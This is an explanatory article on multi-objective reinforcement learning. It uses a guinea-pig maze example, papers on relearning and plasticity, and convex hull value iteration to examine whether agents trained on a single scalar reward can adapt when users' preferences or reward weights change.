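# Can an agent trained on one scalar reward adapt when its reward changes?

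## What does it mean for an agent's reward to change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After every action the agent receives a reward, which in most systems is a single number, and it gradually learns the behaviour that earns the largest total over time. The system's designers choose the rule that sets this number to express what they want. For example, an agent might gain points for each finished delivery and lose points for each litre of fuel it uses. Later the designers may want something else. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued that an agent trained on one number is poorly equipped to adapt to such a change, whereas an agent that receives a separate number for each thing its users care about can switch to suitable behaviour almost at once.

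### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s (such as a robot's position or the water level behind a dam) and the agent picks an action a. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state s′, which depends only on the current state and action. This is the "Markov" property. A reward function assigns a number r to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

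The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of the rewards it collects from some point onwards. Most work discounts that sum with a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps later counts for about 0.35. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes the agent prefer early rewards to late ones. Because the dynamics involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns, so a policy's value is its expected return.

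Many algorithms store something slightly more detailed, the action value Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best policy, each action value depends on the best one available a step later:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the expected value, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Q-learning starts with arbitrary guesses and, after every step, moves Q(s, a) a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted best value in the next state. Once the estimates settle, the agent only has to take the action with the highest Q. But those estimates are totals of the specific reward used during training.

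### Rewards with several parts

The operator of a reservoir with a power plant wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce the vector reward, a list **r** with one number for each objective. The states, actions and dynamics don't change. Returns and action values become lists too, so they no longer rank every pair of policies as single numbers do. If one policy produces more power and another causes less flooding, neither is better until someone decides how much each objective matters.

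That decision is the utility function, a rule that turns a list of rewards or returns into one number. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum. A weight vector **w** holds the relative importance of each objective, and the scalar reward under those weights is

r_w = **w** · **r** = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

By convention the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gives the example of a guinea pig running through a maze it already knows. The maze holds four stashes of food, but the animal can eat only one because the experimenter then returns it to its cage. The reward has two entries, hay and carrot.

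| Location | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The experimenter has several guinea pigs with different tastes. Chester likes only hay, so his weights are [1, 0]. Milo likes only carrot, so his are [0, 1]. Louis likes both equally, so his are [0.5, 0.5]. At location 4, Chester's reward is therefore 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.7, Milo's is 0.4 and Louis's is 0.55. The world is the same for all of them, and only the weights differ. The example leaves out most of what makes reinforcement learning hard. There is no uncertainty, a longer corridor carries no penalty, and a policy amounts to a choice of stash.

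With a weighted sum, applying the weights to each step's reward vector and then adding the results gives the same total as adding the vectors first and then applying the weights. If the weights will never change, a designer can therefore reduce the vector to one number at each step and lose nothing for that task.

It helps to distinguish reward from utility, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends. In the paper's account, the reward is part of the environment's definition, while the utility expresses what the user wants from that environment. In one example, gold nuggets of different sizes lie at different distances from the agent's starting point. It is easy to record which nugget the agent picked up, but much harder to tune the reward so that the agent makes the desired trade-off between a small nugget nearby and a large one far away.

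Given that separation, a "reward change" is a change in the utility function or its weights while the dynamics stay the same. The two kinds of agent receive different evidence of this change. If Louis acquires Chester's tastes, an agent that receives one number for Louis's satisfaction sees the value of location 4 rise from 0.55 to 0.7, while an agent that receives the vector still gets [0.7, 0.4] there.

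### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

The question comes from an argument about intelligence in general. Many reinforcement learning researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides by Doina Precup, attributes this formulation to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Precup, Sutton, David Silver and Satinder Singh went further, proposing that everything we call intelligence serves to help an agent get as much reward as it can from its environment. The abilities they list include perception, language, imitation and generalisation.

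*Reward is enough* defines reward as a scalar observation and adds that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as Vamplew and colleagues point out in their reply. They accept part of its hypothesis, that an agent with a scalar reward can acquire knowledge and learn to imitate. They also write that such an agent may generalise across variations in state, as when a delivery robot starts from a street it has never visited. But they argue that generalising to new tasks "will be problematic", because the agent has observed only its current reward and so has "no basis for adapting its behaviour should the reward signal undergo a significant change". The 2022 journal version of their reply extends this difficulty to changes in user preferences.

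"No basis" is a stronger claim than "problematic", since an agent that finds adapting problematic could still adapt slowly or badly. The paper also doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as significant. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) repeats the claim with the same mixture, saying both that the agent "will struggle" and that it lacks the basis for adapting.

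The milder reading, that the claim concerns what an agent can do before it has had time to relearn, is probably the right one. Nine of the twelve authors also wrote the practical guide with Hayes and colleagues, which acknowledges that an agent could learn a single policy and adapt it as the user's utility function changes. The guide adds that this agent would behave sub-optimally for a period, which an agent with a suitable set of policies learned in advance would avoid.

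The two sides may also mean different things by a change of task. Silver and his co-authors define generalisation as an ability that an agent needs while maximising its cumulative reward in a single complex environment. In that setting, a new task seems more like a new situation under the old reward than a new reward. Each side also regards the other's framework as a special case of its own. Vamplew and colleagues are formally correct, since a scalar is a vector of length one and a scalar problem is a multi-objective problem whose utility function returns that one number unchanged. However, this doesn't establish how well any particular agent adapts.

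### Four kinds of change

The weights can change while the objectives stay the same. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a government planning ten or fifteen years ahead weighs cost, effectiveness, versatility and the protection of personnel, and the next government weighs them differently. In the maze, Louis's weights change from [0.5, 0.5] to [1, 0]. A weight can also start at zero. Chester has no interest in carrot, but every reward vector still includes an entry for it, so if he later develops a taste for it, only his weights change.

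Changing the form of the utility function is a bigger change than adjusting its weights. Suppose a vet starts to judge Louis's diet by whichever food he gets less of. Location 3 now scores 0.6, location 4 scores 0.4, and locations 1 and 2 score 0. No choice of weights gives those scores, because location 1 scores 0 only if the weight on hay is zero, and location 2 scores 0 only if the weight on carrot is zero. With both weights at zero, location 3 would score 0 too.

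The order of scoring and averaging also matters. If Louis alternates between locations 1 and 2, every meal scores 0, but his average meal is [0.5, 0.5], which scores 0.5. The vet has to decide whether to score each meal or the average diet. Hayes and colleagues call scoring each meal expected scalarised returns and scoring the average scalarised expected returns. They illustrate the choice with a commuter. One employer cares only whether she is usually on time, while another fines her for every late arrival. Her best route may depend on the employer, even though the roads and journey times are the same.

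This kind of change can arise even when the environment supplies only one number. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company whose reward is the quantity it extracts. Its utility is the money that quantity brings in, minus a contractual penalty and an estimated reputational cost if it delivers less than it promised. If management revises the reputational estimate, sending most of the workforce on a risky exploratory dig may become more or less worthwhile. An agent could learn policies for a range of such estimates in advance, all from the same scalar reward. So "scalar" in the original claim has to mean a number that already includes the designer's trade-offs, rather than a measurement to which someone later applies a utility function.

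People may also begin to care about something that nobody measured. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls city traffic, with total pollution as one of its objectives. When a map of the results shows high pollution around a school, the engineers split that objective into one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. In the maze, the equivalent would be people suddenly caring about pesticide. The hay and carrot entries do not contain that information, so no reweighting of them can produce it. The promise that Vamplew and colleagues make does not cover this case, because their agent learns about "all components of the vector reward they are receiving" and pesticide is not one of those components.

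A change in dynamics is a separate problem. If the experimenter blocks the corridor to location 3, or moves the food from one stash to another, Louis's preferences stay the same but what he has learned no longer works. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) distinguishes task generalisation, where only the reward function varies, from dynamics generalisation, where only the dynamics vary. In one test of dynamics generalisation, he trained agents in simulations with the bodies' mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then ran them on the same tasks at 1 and 2 times the usual values.

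Papers do not always separate a change in reward from a change in dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) treats shifts in the transition probabilities and shifts in the reward process as changes in the environment. Teoh and colleagues do distinguish them, using Kirk and colleagues' list of four things that can vary: the initial state, the dynamics, the agent's observations and the reward function. But their benchmark mainly varies the initial states and the dynamics, so low scores on it are weak evidence about how multi-objective agents cope when preferences change.

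### Being told of a change and having to discover it

An agent may receive the new reward weights directly, as when a passenger sets a car to "comfort" instead of "speed", or the reward may change without the agent being told. Teoh and colleagues make a similar distinction for environments in general. If the agent can observe which environment it is in, the designer can add that information to the state and treat the whole family of environments as one large problem. Otherwise, the agent must form a belief about which environment it is in from its history of states, actions and rewards.

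Rewards that depend on users often change without any signal to the agent. A sensor can sometimes detect a change in a physical environment, but *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* notes that a shift in user preference or demand may not be detectable by a sensor. In the method it analyses, the agent follows the best policy for the environment it has learned while running a statistical test for change, and starts learning afresh when the test signals one. This is close to optimal under the paper's assumptions. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) also gives a Q-learning agent ways to detect and respond to changes in its rewards, and to new actions as they become available.

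An agent may have to give up reward to detect a change, because the policy that brings the most reward may be poor at exposing one. In the maze, location 3 holds equal amounts of hay and carrot, and weights add up to 1, so it gives every animal a reward of 0.6. It is also Louis's best stash. If his tastes drift until they match Chester's, an agent that keeps sending him to location 3 and sees only his satisfaction will still receive 0.6, although location 1 would now yield 1. To notice the change, the agent would have to try a stash it had no reason to visit.

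An agent with a vector reward has the same difficulty. Its rewards are amounts of hay and carrot, which stay the same at every stash when Louis changes his mind, so exploring cannot reveal his new weights. Someone has to supply them, or the agent has to ask, for instance by having a user rank several possible outcomes, as Hayes and colleagues suggest. When Vamplew and colleagues say that such an agent can adapt "almost immediately", they are counting from the moment it has the new utility function. Finding out that function can take much longer.

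## Why does a single scalar reward leave an agent without guidance after a change?

Suppose someone tells the agent its new weights when they change, so it doesn't have to detect the change or ask about it. An agent that has recorded hay and carrot separately can use the new weights to work out what each stash is worth. Vamplew and colleagues claim that an agent trained on one number cannot, but they don't prove it. There is a short proof for weighted sums, which also shows where the claim stops being true.

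### What one number leaves out

The designer multiplies the reward vector by the weights before the agent receives anything. The agent observes states, its own actions and the product **w** · **r**, but never **r** itself, and everything it learns has to come from those observations. Barrett and Narayanan write the Q-learning equation for a fixed weight vector as

Q_w(s, a) = E[ **w** · **r** + γ max Q_w(s′, a′) ]

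The vector appears only inside the product. Replacing it with another vector that has the same product changes no term of the equation, so the action values and the policy stay the same. This holds for any other learning algorithm too, because two agents that start out identical, receive the same observations and make the same random draws must end up with identical memories, whether those are a table, a neural network or a complete log of the past.

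Many reward vectors have the same product with the weights **w**. Louis, who likes hay and carrot equally, gets 0.6 from [0.6, 0.6], [1, 0.2] or [0.2, 1]. Adding a vector **n** to the reward makes no difference to the agent whenever **w** · **n** = 0. The vectors it cannot tell apart form a line when there are two objectives and a nine-dimensional space when there are ten.

The difference starts to matter when the weights change to **w**′. Unless **w**′ is a multiple of **w**, there is some **n** for which **w** · **n** = 0 but **w**′ · **n** ≠ 0. Two environments that looked the same under the old weights can therefore require different behaviour under the new ones, and the agent has nothing in memory to show which one it is in.

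### A proof in the maze

Suppose an agent trained for Chester, who likes only hay, visits every stash often enough to learn its exact value to him. The table gives the value of each stash for each guinea pig. The last row describes a variant of location 1 needed for the proof.

| Location | [hay, carrot] | Chester [1, 0] | Louis [0.5, 0.5] | Milo [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 0] | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
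| 2 | [0, 1] | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | [0.6, 0.6] | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | [0.7, 0.4] | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 1 with added carrot | [1, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent learns the values 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.7 and settles on location 1. If it keeps going there for Louis, it earns 0.5, although location 3 would give 0.6. For Milo, it earns nothing there, while location 2 would give 1.

The old policy can be wrong, and even a cleverer agent couldn't always work out the best choice from the old values. Suppose the experimenter had put carrot worth 1 next to the hay at location 1. Chester ignores carrot, so the agent's rewards, values and policy would have been the same. But Louis's best stash is at location 3 in the original maze and location 1 in the altered one. The agent has the same memory in both mazes and receives the same announcement about Louis's weights, so it makes the same choice in both and is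 wrong in at least one.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the best the agent can do is pick location 1 four times in five and location 3 otherwise, which only limits its average loss to 0.08 in either maze. More training under the old weights wouldn't help either, since the agent would learn nothing about carrot from a million further runs for Chester. If it knows that Chester's weights were [1, 0], it can work out how much hay is at every stash, but not how much carrot.

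The loss can be small, however. If Chester's weights move from [1, 0] to [1 − δ, δ], leaving location 1 can gain at most δ times the extra carrot available elsewhere, because no other stash has more hay. Barrett and Narayanan calculate that location 1 remains the best stash until the weight on hay falls to 0.6. The original claim concerns a "significant change" in reward, and in this maze the best behaviour changes only when δ passes 0.4. The agent cannot work out this threshold, because it depends on the amount of carrot at location 3.

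### Solving for the vector

The proof needs an agent that has seen rewards under only one set of weights. Suppose instead that the agent served Chester first and Louis afterwards, and kept a record of both periods. At location 4 it received 0.7 for Chester and 0.55 for Louis. If it knows both weight vectors, it can write h for hay and c for carrot and solve

1h + 0c = 0.7

0.5h + 0.5c = 0.55

The solution is h = 0.7 and c = 0.4, which is the reward vector at location 4. The agent can now calculate that this stash is worth 0.4 to Milo, whom it has never served. With d objectives, it needs rewards for the same state and action under d linearly independent weight vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the matrix W has these weight vectors as rows and **y** lists the recorded rewards, then the reward vector is **r** = W⁻¹**y**.

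An agent whose users often change their minds could collect this data without receiving a vector, but it would have to know which weights applied at each time and store the rewards themselves. It couldn't use the best values it learned instead, because they belong to different policies. Chester's best attainable value is 1, at location 1, and Louis's is 0.6, at location 3. Solving the equations with those two numbers gives [1, 0.2], which doesn't match any stash in the maze.

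The calculation is also sensitive to small errors in the recorded rewards when the weight vectors are nearly the same. With [0.5, 0.5] and [0.51, 0.49], an error of 0.01 in one reward changes the estimated amount of hay by about 0.5.

The proof also assumes that the agent learns about carrot only through its reward, whereas a real guinea pig can smell and taste its food. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a scalar reward might construct its own internal reward signals, much as evolution, which optimises only for reproduction, has produced animals with sensors for particular nutrients. To do so, the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and they expect designers to find it easier to specify several rewards directly. This is a reason to prefer vector rewards, but a scalar-reward agent might still have learned something useful from its other observations.

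### Learning again under the new reward

Once new rewards arrive, the agent can learn from them. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley write in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that the agent must then discard its policy and learn a new one. It may be able to keep its model of the dynamics, but it still needs "considerable observations" of the new reward and performs sub-optimally until it has them. This fits the milder reading of "no basis for adapting", in which the phrase describes only the moment of the change.

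The length of the bad period depends heavily on where the agent gathers its new experience. An agent that knew it should start afresh could learn the new rewards in four runs, one to each stash. An ordinary Q-learning agent may do much worse. Suppose the agent trained for Chester now receives Milo's rewards. It always goes to the stash with the highest estimate, and each run moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. It starts with location 1, which no longer gives any reward. After nine runs split between locations 1 and 4, both estimates have dropped below 0.6, so the agent moves to location 3. The estimate and the reward there are both 0.6, so the estimate stops changing and the agent keeps returning. It never tries location 2, where the estimate is still 0 from its training for Chester, although the reward is now 1.

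Random exploration eventually solves this. If the agent picks a stash at random on one run in ten, it reaches location 2 about once in 40 runs. The estimate for location 2 takes nine visits to rise above 0.6, so the agent needs about 360 runs on average to find the best policy.

*Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar delay in a small experiment. The environment was a chain of states with a rewarding goal at each end, and the size of the rewards changed every 50 episodes over 300 episodes. A Q-learning agent that kept its old estimates adapted more slowly because it first had to overcome their bias. Another agent combined its longer-term estimates with a fast correction based on a single feature correlated with the reward, and readjusted within five episodes of each change. Both agents received a scalar reward, so slow relearning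 isn't inevitable. But the faster agent benefited from a conveniently chosen feature. With all four available features, the same method failed to learn a meaningful policy in the first 50 episodes.

Larger systems often have another source of delay, a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience on which the agent trains repeatedly. After a reward change, the buffer is full of out-of-date rewards. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, measured the effect in Catch, a small game with a paddle and a falling ball. Luo ran each agent 18 times, moving the reward after 87,000 interactions with the game and then allowing another 87,000 for recovery. In the table, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means ideal play. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, while Disco103 uses an update rule that an automated search discovered.

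| Agent | Runs reaching 0.8 | Runs reaching 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 steps | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| DQN, buffer of 28,672 steps | 11 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| DQN, large buffer emptied at the change | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Disco103 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The large buffer could hold the agent's entire history before the change, and at the end of the run about an eighth of its contents would still date from that period. Emptying the buffer made a large difference, so much of the failure in the first row comes from the choice of buffer. All the agents received a single scalar reward per step, and Disco103 recovered every time. However, these results come from a single preprint about a very small game, and a run counts as a success even if it crossed the threshold only briefly.

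Stale data may not be the whole explanation. When Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions instead of moving the reward, DQN with an emptied buffer reached 0.8 in all 18 runs, after about 9,600 interactions on average. After the reward moved, the average was about 62,800, with failed runs counted as the full 87,000. The task might be harder with the reward in its new place, the agent might have explored too little, or the network might have become hard to retrain.

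### Networks that become harder to retrain

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) uses "loss of plasticity" to describe how training a neural network on a sequence of tasks can interfere with its ability to adapt to new information. The network may be unable to fit the new training data, or it may fit the data but generalise poorly to new inputs. One mechanism researchers have linked to this loss is growth in the network's weights, which reduces the effect of each update. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is unknown, although inactive neurons and large weights often accompany the problem. Researchers therefore tend to infer plasticity from performance, which also depends on exploration and stale data.

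Loss of plasticity isn't specific to scalar rewards. A network that predicts hay and carrot separately could lose plasticity too, but it has less need to retrain if a change of taste only requires reweighting its existing predictions.

The effect can be severe when the whole task changes. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports a test in which agents cycled 20 times through four miniature Atari games, with 15 million steps per game in each cycle. Across eight random seeds, agents using PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, lost their ability to learn over time, while a modified optimiser kept performance steady. But each switch changed the images, dynamics and rewards together, and the experimenters also shuffled the input channels. The continual-learning tests in *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for plasticity loss, likewise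 change the visual features or the whole task, so neither source shows how much damage changing only the reward would do.

The speed of the change probably also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that networks can stay plastic when their environment changes gradually, and that simulating a gradual transition reduces the damage from an abrupt one. If this carries over to rewards, a slow drift in users' preferences should do less harm than a sudden reversal.

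In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task in which only the reward changed. They rewarded HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, for moving forward during the first million steps and for moving backward after that. For some agents, the training program inflated the rewards, multiplying each new one by a factor that grew by 2% every 100,000 steps. It didn't rescale rewards already in the replay buffer, so a new reward counted about 22% more than one from a million steps earlier. With eight runs per condition, the agents with inflated rewards recovered faster after the change (p = 0.044), but the two groups later performed similarly.

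Lee and colleagues suggest that inflation may help by keeping neurons active, but the experiment doesn't show that inactive neurons caused the slow recovery. Inflation also makes the agent rely more on recent experience, which would help after a change even if no neurons were inactive. The experiment had few runs and a p-value just under 0.05, so it is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

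Luo also reversed the sign of the reward in Catch. Disco103 and A2C, another method that adjusts the policy directly, both finished with scores close to 1. So a network can still learn after its reward is completely reversed, at least in a small game and after one change. Missing the ball may also be easier than catching it.

A cleaner test would give the same new reward to a trained network and a fresh one, with the same data and amount of exploration, and compare how fast they learn. The fresh network might sometimes learn faster. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that continuing to train an old network works well when the tasks are similar but can hurt performance when they are not, and that starting from scratch avoids this. But starting from scratch discards whatever is still useful. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement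 Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) states that it isn't clear which old parameters or data an agent should preserve.

In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) found that preserving old learning can work better than resetting the network. In their test, an agent moved through four rooms that contained a green box and a yellow box. The first task gave +1 for reaching the green box and −1 for reaching the yellow one, and the second task swapped the two rewards. The agent went through both tasks twice. Over five random seeds, versions of DQN that protected old parameters from large changes beat a version that reset its last layer halfway through training.

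Chua and colleagues conclude that instability was a bigger obstacle than lost plasticity, though they didn't measure plasticity directly. How slippery the floor was also kept changing, so the dynamics varied along with the reward. Because each task came back, remembering it helped the agent. Memory would help less with a reward unlike any the agent had faced before.

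## How does a multi-objective agent keep every policy it may need?

An old policy is useful after a reward change only if the agent can work out its value under the new reward. An agent with a vector reward can do this by recording each policy's expected return separately for every objective. If a policy's value vector is **V** and the new weights are **w**′, its new value is **w**′ · **V**, even if the agent has never used those weights before. The simplest methods that use this idea store these values in tables, with an entry for every state and action.

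### A store of old policies

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that adds to a store of policies as preferences change. When new weights arrive, the agent saves its current policy π along with the value vector **V**(π). It then looks for the stored policy that is worth most under the new weights, a rule that Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write in roughly this form:

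starting policy = argmax **w**′ · **V**(π)

The maximum is over all the policies in the store. The agent follows the winner at first and improves it through further learning.

In *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues describe a rule that keeps near-duplicate policies out of the store. After learning under the new weights, the agent stores the new policy only if it beats the starting policy by more than a set threshold.

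Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the agent in the guinea pigs' maze serves Chester, Louis and Milo in turn. For Chester, it learns to go to location 1 and stores the vector [1, 0]. Under Louis's weights, that policy is worth 0.5. Further learning leads to location 3, which is worth 0.6. The gain exceeds the threshold, so the agent also stores [0.6, 0.6]. For Milo, it starts with the policy for location 3, because location 1 is now worth nothing, and eventually finds location 2. After that, the store contains a best policy for any mixture of tastes. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would have discarded the policy for location 3, and whenever Louis came back it would start with a policy worth 0.1 less than the best one.

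There are infinitely many weight vectors, so the method is practical only if a few policies are good enough for nearly all of them. Natarajan and Tadepalli found that a small number was enough in two test problems, network routing and a version of Buridan's ass. In network routing, the agent chooses paths for data. Buridan's ass is a donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally distant plates of food. Reinforcement learning versions of the puzzle can give the donkey a reason to hesitate, since someone may steal the food from whichever plate it leaves.

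Routing suits such methods because a network's priorities can change quickly, for example from saving battery power during routine monitoring to making sure an emergency alert gets through. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) proposes that each device in a network of small connected devices keep its own table of action values and learn for several preferences at once.

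Abels and colleagues credit Natarajan and Tadepalli with showing that continuing from an earlier policy is much better than starting from scratch. But an old policy can also be a bad starting point. Mehta and colleagues tested stored policies in a simplified strategy game in which a peasant gathers wood and gold and fights off enemies. Each agent learned under up to ten randomly drawn weight vectors and then faced a new one. An ordinary agent did slightly worse with stored policies than when it carried over only its model of the dynamics. The researchers attributed this to the agent always reusing old values, even when it had little experience to draw on.

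A second agent divided the game into subtasks, such as walking to a place, and stored separate values for each. After learning under a single weight vector, it adapted very quickly when the weights changed. The best route to a gold mine is the same whatever gold is worth, so the agent had to learn it only once. In the journal version of this work, Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008) report significant transfer for both kinds of agent, with a larger benefit for the one that used subtasks. The value vector shows how much an old policy will earn under new weights, but not how long the agent will take to improve it.

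### Finding every policy in advance

An agent with a policy store still has to learn whenever none of its policies suits the new weights. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm, convex hull value iteration, does this learning beforehand. It finds what researchers now call a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weight vector. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term "unknown weights scenario" for such problems, in which the agent finds out the weights after learning but before acting.

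Three policies are enough for the maze:

| Weight on hay (h) | Best stash | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Location 1 | h |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Location 3 | 0.6 |
| Below 0.4 | Location 2 | 1 − h |

Location 4 is never best. It is worth 0.4 + 0.3h, which is more than location 3 is worth only when h is above two thirds, and location 1 is worth even more then. An animal can also do better than location 4 by going to location 1 on one run in four and to location 3 on the rest. Its average meal is then [0.7, 0.45], which has as much hay as location 4 and more carrot. A user whose utility function isn't a weighted sum might still prefer location 4, but a convex coverage set doesn't have to include it.

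The name comes from geometry. If each stash is a point on a graph of hay against carrot, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make around the points. Locations 1, 2 and 3 are its corners, and location 4 lies just inside the edge between 1 and 3.

Finding the corners is easy when there are four policies to compare, but a longer task has far too many to list. Barrett and Narayanan therefore build the set up state by state. They start from ordinary value iteration, which uses known dynamics to recompute every action value from the values one step later until the numbers settle. Each update takes the maximum over the next actions, and that maximum depends on the weights. To avoid choosing weights, they replace the single value Q(s, a) with a set of value vectors, written here as C(s, a). It holds one vector for each way of continuing that is best under some weights. The update becomes

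C(s, a) = E[ **r** + γ hull ∪ C(s′, a′) ]

The union ∪ pools the vectors for all the actions a′ available in the next state, and "hull" keeps only the vectors that are best for at least one **w**.

### The update step by step

The maze needs a second decision to show how this works. Suppose each run begins at a fork, where the left passage leads to locations 1 and 4 and the right passage leads to locations 2 and 3. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

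The calculation starts at the far end. In the left passage, the set is {[1, 0], [0.7, 0.4]}. Location 4, with value [0.7, 0.4], stays in the set because an animal that has already turned left should choose that location if its weight on hay is below about 0.57. In the right passage, the set is {[0, 1], [0.6, 0.6]}.

The next operation is scaling, which multiplies every vector by γ because the food is one step further away from the fork. Turning left now has the set {[0.9, 0], [0.63, 0.36]}, and turning right has {[0, 0.9], [0.54, 0.54]}. Translation then adds the reward for the turn itself to every vector, which changes nothing here because that reward is zero.

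At the fork, the algorithm pools the two sets and removes [0.63, 0.36], the vector for location 4. The three remaining vectors are for locations 1, 2 and 3, as in the original maze.

Translation can change this result. If the left passage contained a shaving of carrot worth 0.1, turning left would have the set {[0.9, 0.1], [0.63, 0.46]}. Location 4 would then be best for hay weights between about 0.47 and 0.57, a range that includes Louis's weight. If the algorithm had discarded location 4 in the left passage because location 3 looked better overall, it would have missed this option.

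When an action's outcome is random, the algorithm must also sum vectors. Suppose a swinging door at the fork sends the animal left or right with equal probability. The algorithm adds half of each vector from the left passage to half of each vector from the right passage, and keeps the sums that are best for some weights. The averages below leave out the discount, which would shrink them all by the same factor.

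| If sent left | If sent right | Average [hay, carrot] | Best when h is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | Location 3 | [0.8, 0.3] | above 0.57 |
| Location 4 | Location 3 | [0.65, 0.5] | between 0.4 and 0.57 |
| Location 4 | Location 2 | [0.35, 0.7] | below 0.4 |
| Location 1 | Location 2 | [0.5, 0.5] | never |

The last combination is excluded because its two choices are never both best for the same animal. Location 1 is best in the left passage only when h is above 0.57, and location 2 is best in the right passage only when h is below 0.4.

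Once someone supplies the weights, the agent extracts an ordinary action value from the set:

Q_w(s, a) = max **w** · **q**, over all vectors **q** in C(s, a)

Barrett and Narayanan prove that this gives the correct value by applying the extraction to both sides of their update. After the door has swung, the agent can choose the best stash on whichever side it ends up. The maximum over all the sums therefore equals the sum of the separate maxima, and the set update reduces to ordinary value iteration for **w**. This is true at every stage of the calculation, so the algorithm needs no more sweeps through the states than ordinary value iteration would for a single weight vector, although each sweep takes longer.

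### Six ways to gather resources

Barrett and Narayanan also ran the algorithm on a small grid modelled on strategy games. An agent leaves its home base to fetch two resources, R1 and R2, and can carry both at once. It receives a reward for each resource it brings home. Two squares, E1 and E2, hold enemies. Each time the agent steps on one, it has a 10% chance of being attacked. If attacked, it receives a penalty, loses everything it is carrying and returns to base. The reward vector has one entry for attacks and one for each resource, and γ is 0.9.

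The algorithm found six policies that are best for some non-negative weights:

| Resources | Route |
|---|---|
| R2 only | Directly, avoiding both enemies |
| R1 and R2 | Through both enemy squares |
| R1 and R2 | Through E2 but around E1 |
| R1 only | Through E1 in both directions |
| R1 only | Through E1 once |
| R1 only | Around both enemies |

Three of the six policies fetch only R1, and they differ in how much danger the agent accepts to save time. A designer with one fixed set of weights would find just one of these policies, and might not realise that a slightly different penalty for attacks would have led to another route. The experiment demonstrates the algorithm on only one small problem and doesn't compare its running time with anything else.

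### Learning about policies the agent isn't following

Value iteration requires a model of the environment's dynamics. According to Barrett and Narayanan, an agent can also learn the sets from experience, but only with an off-policy method, which can learn about policies other than the one the agent is following. This is necessary because the sets describe many policies and the agent can follow only one at a time.

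Suppose the agent is serving Chester, so it turns left and goes to location 1. An on-policy method learns the results of the agent's current behavior, so it would record [1, 0] as the outcome of turning left. Q-learning is off-policy, because its update uses the best available next action whether or not the agent takes it. A set-based version can update the left turn with the vectors for both stashes, including the visit to location 4 that Louis would want after turning left.

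An agent that learns off-policy still has to explore. It must visit location 4 at least once to learn what is there, even though that visit gives Chester a poorer meal.

### What happens when the weights change

Once the sets have settled, the agent can adapt to new weights with one maximisation over the stored vectors. At its home base on the resource grid, it has six vectors with three entries each, so it can find the best policy with 18 multiplications and a few additions and comparisons. It needs no new experience, whereas the Q-learning agent that switched from Chester to Milo needed about 360 runs on average. This supports Vamplew and colleagues' claim that adaptation is almost immediate, provided that the set is complete, the dynamics haven't changed and the agent has the new weights.

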